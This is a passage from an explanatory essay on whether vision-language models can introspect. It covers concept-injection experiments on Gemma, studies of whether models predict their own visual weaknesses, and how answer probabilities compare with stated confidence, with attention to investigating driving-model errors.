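Injection strength affected whether Gemma reported the concept as a thought or as an object in view. It never reported seeing the concept at half the usual strength, but did so in 23% of trials at the usual strength and 51% at double strength. This resembles what Dijkstra and Fleming found in people, who judge a strong enough signal to be real, whatever its source.

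The wording of the question mattered just as much. When the researchers left out the sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image, correct naming fell from 35% to 10%, and Gemma reported the concept as visible in 65% of trials. When they asked about the thought before the image, Gemma named nothing correctly. The information was still there under that wording, because Gemma named 39% of the concepts when the researchers pushed a late layer of the network towards answering "yes". Under the original wording, the same push produced false alarms in up to 83% of trials without an injection, so it was not a general remedy.

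In the trials so far, the researchers injected the concept while the model wrote its answer. They also altered the activations that carry the image. Gemma then reported the concept as visible in up to 62% of trials and almost never as a thought. When they added random noise in the same places, it reported an injected thought in up to 46% of trials. Gemma could therefore detect a meaningless disturbance in its visual activations, but it reported a meaningful one as something it saw. This is hard to call a failure of introspection, because a system that reports what it sees ought to report a pizza if researchers change its representation of the picture to that of a pizza, unless some trace of the tampering remains.

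Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 real photographs, using a prompt that didn't mention thoughts. When they injected an absent object into the image activations, 87% of the captions mentioned it, compared with none without the injection. In one example, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. But when the researchers asked "Is there a pizza in the image?" or the equivalent for another object, "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and random noise raised them about as much. An investigator who checked a model's account with yes-or-no questions could miss an error that a free description would expose.

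Models can also confuse sources when nobody has changed their activations. With one rewording of the instructions, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures, naming "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) tested whether 11 models track which input a piece of information came from. The models relied both on how the prompt was laid out and on what the information was like, and they tended to rely more on the second when text and images differed sharply. A driving model that receives a route instruction as well as camera images could similarly report seeing a right turn it had only read about.

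### Knowing which scenes are hard

A driver who knows that she sees poorly at dusk can slow down or let someone else drive. Also in November, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether models can predict which visual tasks they will do badly. They used 27 open and 6 commercial models and 12,855 questions of 13 kinds, such as counting objects, reading text and judging which of two things is closer. Before a model answered any questions, they described one kind to it, showed it two examples, and asked what percentage of 100 new ones it would get right.

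The open models predicted an average accuracy of 84% and reached 72%. A model that overestimates its accuracy on every task could still rank the tasks correctly by difficulty, so Kim and Moon compared the tasks in pairs. The models correctly predicted which of the two would be harder for them only 52% of the time. Predictions based on the other open models' average accuracy were right 94% of the time, because tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for all of them. With different example questions, the 52% rose to between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%. When the researchers asked each model about "a typical vision-language model" instead of itself, its answers identified its own harder task 59% of the time, slightly more often than the original 52%.

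Newer commercial models predict their overall scores more accurately, or at least err on the low side, but they still get the details wrong. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and scored 87%, yet it expected to do worst at finding small objects in large images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 18 percentage points less than it achieved. Both were fairly good at predicting how much blur, compression, noise and covered-up areas would lower their accuracy. Their errors were only 2 and 3 points larger than if they had assumed the open models' average loss, compared with 15 points for the typical open model. On counting, Sonnet 5.5 did much better than that assumption, because its accuracy held up in crowded scenes where the open models' accuracy collapsed. Of the 27 open models, 22 had predicted that they would count 21 to 50 objects about as well as one to three.

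To look for knowledge that is specific to one model, Kim and Moon removed whatever the other models' results could explain. They fitted two straight lines across the kinds of task:

accuracy = a + b × (other models' average) + departure in accuracy

prediction = c + d × (other models' average) + departure in prediction

If a model's predictions reflect its own peculiarities, they should be high where it does unusually well and low where it does unusually badly, so the departures in prediction and accuracy should rise and fall together. These are some of the figures for GLM-4.6V-Flash, a fairly typical open model. Accuracies and predictions are percentages, and departures are in percentage points.

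| Task | Accuracy | Other models | Departure in accuracy | Prediction | Departure in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small objects | 76 | 66 | +8 | 82 | −4 |
| Reading text | 81 | 72 | +6 | 98 | +13 |
| Counting | 77 | 71 | +3 | 87 | +1 |
| Visual mathematics | 52 | 57 | −5 | 82 | −6 |

GLM was right about reading and mathematics but wrong about small objects, its greatest relative strength. Across the 11 tasks that Kim and Moon scored, its two departures had a correlation of 0.33. The open models averaged 0.12, which could be due to chance.

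### What the probabilities add

Kim and Moon also looked at the probabilities that a model gives to the pieces of its own answer, and combined them into a single figure for each reply:

answer probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a reply has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the answer probability is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. The researchers had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged the answer probabilities. These averages correlated with the models' particular strengths and weaknesses at 0.26, or at 0.36 when the researchers used all the questions. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions did not correlate with a model's strengths and weaknesses, so the signal does not come from the questions alone. When the researchers asked a model right after each answer how likely that answer was to be right,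 the correlation was 0.13.

The contrast was sharper for GPT-6.1 Terra. Its stated predictions correlated negatively with its actual strengths (−0.45), while its answer probabilities correlated positively with them, at 0.16 when taken from five questions per task and 0.49 when taken from all the questions. Kim and Moon could not make this comparison for Claude Sonnet 5.5 because users cannot see its probabilities. An investigator would face the same obstacle unless the manufacturer had logged the probabilities.

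The signal is real but weak. Kim and Moon tested whether it could help a model decide which tasks to pass to a stronger system. They scored each ordering of the tasks on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the ideal one. Ordering tasks by answer probability scored 0.22 even with all the questions, while ordering them by other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

Training did not close the gap. Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own past accuracy, then tested them on kinds of tasks that were not in the training. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall, but picked the harder of two new tasks only 48% to 68% of the time. They learned just as much about which tasks were hard when trained on another model's accuracy instead. Most of these experiments ran with written reasoning switched off. In a smaller test with it switched on, two models gave less overconfident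 estimates, but one still picked the harder task only 56% of the time and the other 78%.

The probabilities can also fail when a driver would need them most. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on photographs of food, damaged in various ways, with four possible labels each. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 87% to 90%, however bad the images were. Its answer probabilities were much more informative. With strong glare, it got 87 of 100 photographs right, and a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in 91% of comparisons. (The similar figure for undamaged photographs means little, because the model made only one mistake on them.) On severely darkened photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, about the level of guessing, but the average answer probability fell by only about 6 percentage points and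 no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. A car that relied on these probabilities at night could misread the road and still assign its answer a high probability.

### From drawings and injections to real failures

Nemitz and colleagues chose how much of each apple was red, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose which concept to add, so the failures they studied are artificial.

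The drawings show that a model can state a rule and not follow it, even when the decision is easy and the model can measure everything the rule mentions. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen in traffic, because the models had to invent a rule for a question that rarely comes up. A driving model might more closely follow a rule it had used in thousands of training scenes.

Injections show that a model can report an object that was not in the picture, and that it often has no reliable way to distinguish that object from those that were. But ordinary hallucinations may arise differently. A model that reports a dog where there is only a shadow may have misread the shadow, or may have inferred a dog because the scene is a park. Neither error necessarily resembles the effect of a direction that researchers add at a fifth of the strength of the normal activations. Khezresmaeilzadeh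 and colleagues leave open whether ordinary hallucinations work like injected ones. Kim and Moon used real mistakes, but they asked about whole categories of task. Even an accurate report from a model that it counts badly would not explain to an investigator why it missed a particular cyclist.

A more decisive experiment would use mistakes the model makes on its own. Researchers could collect several hundred road scenes in which a model reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and immediately ask it whether it misread something in the image or inferred a pedestrian from the surroundings. They would then edit the image to find the cause themselves. If the pedestrian disappears from the report when they erase a post, the model misread the post. If it disappears when they leave the post and remove the crosswalk, the model inferred the pedestrian from the surroundings. Some mistakes will depend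 on both, and those should count as a third answer. Researchers could also brighten or enlarge pedestrians the model missed until it reports them, which would help separate a failure to see from a failure to know.

Researchers would then need to compare the model's answers with those of two competitors. One would be a near-identical model, trained on the same number of solved cases, that guesses the cause of each mistake from the scene and the mistaken report. The other would be a simple program that guesses from the answer probabilities alone. The most informative scenes would be those that look alike to an outsider but led to mistakes with different causes. If the model explained these mistakes better than both competitors did, even when researchers reworded the question, it would have information about its own mistakes that the recording does not contain. If it did no better, an investigator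 could work from the recording alone and lose nothing.
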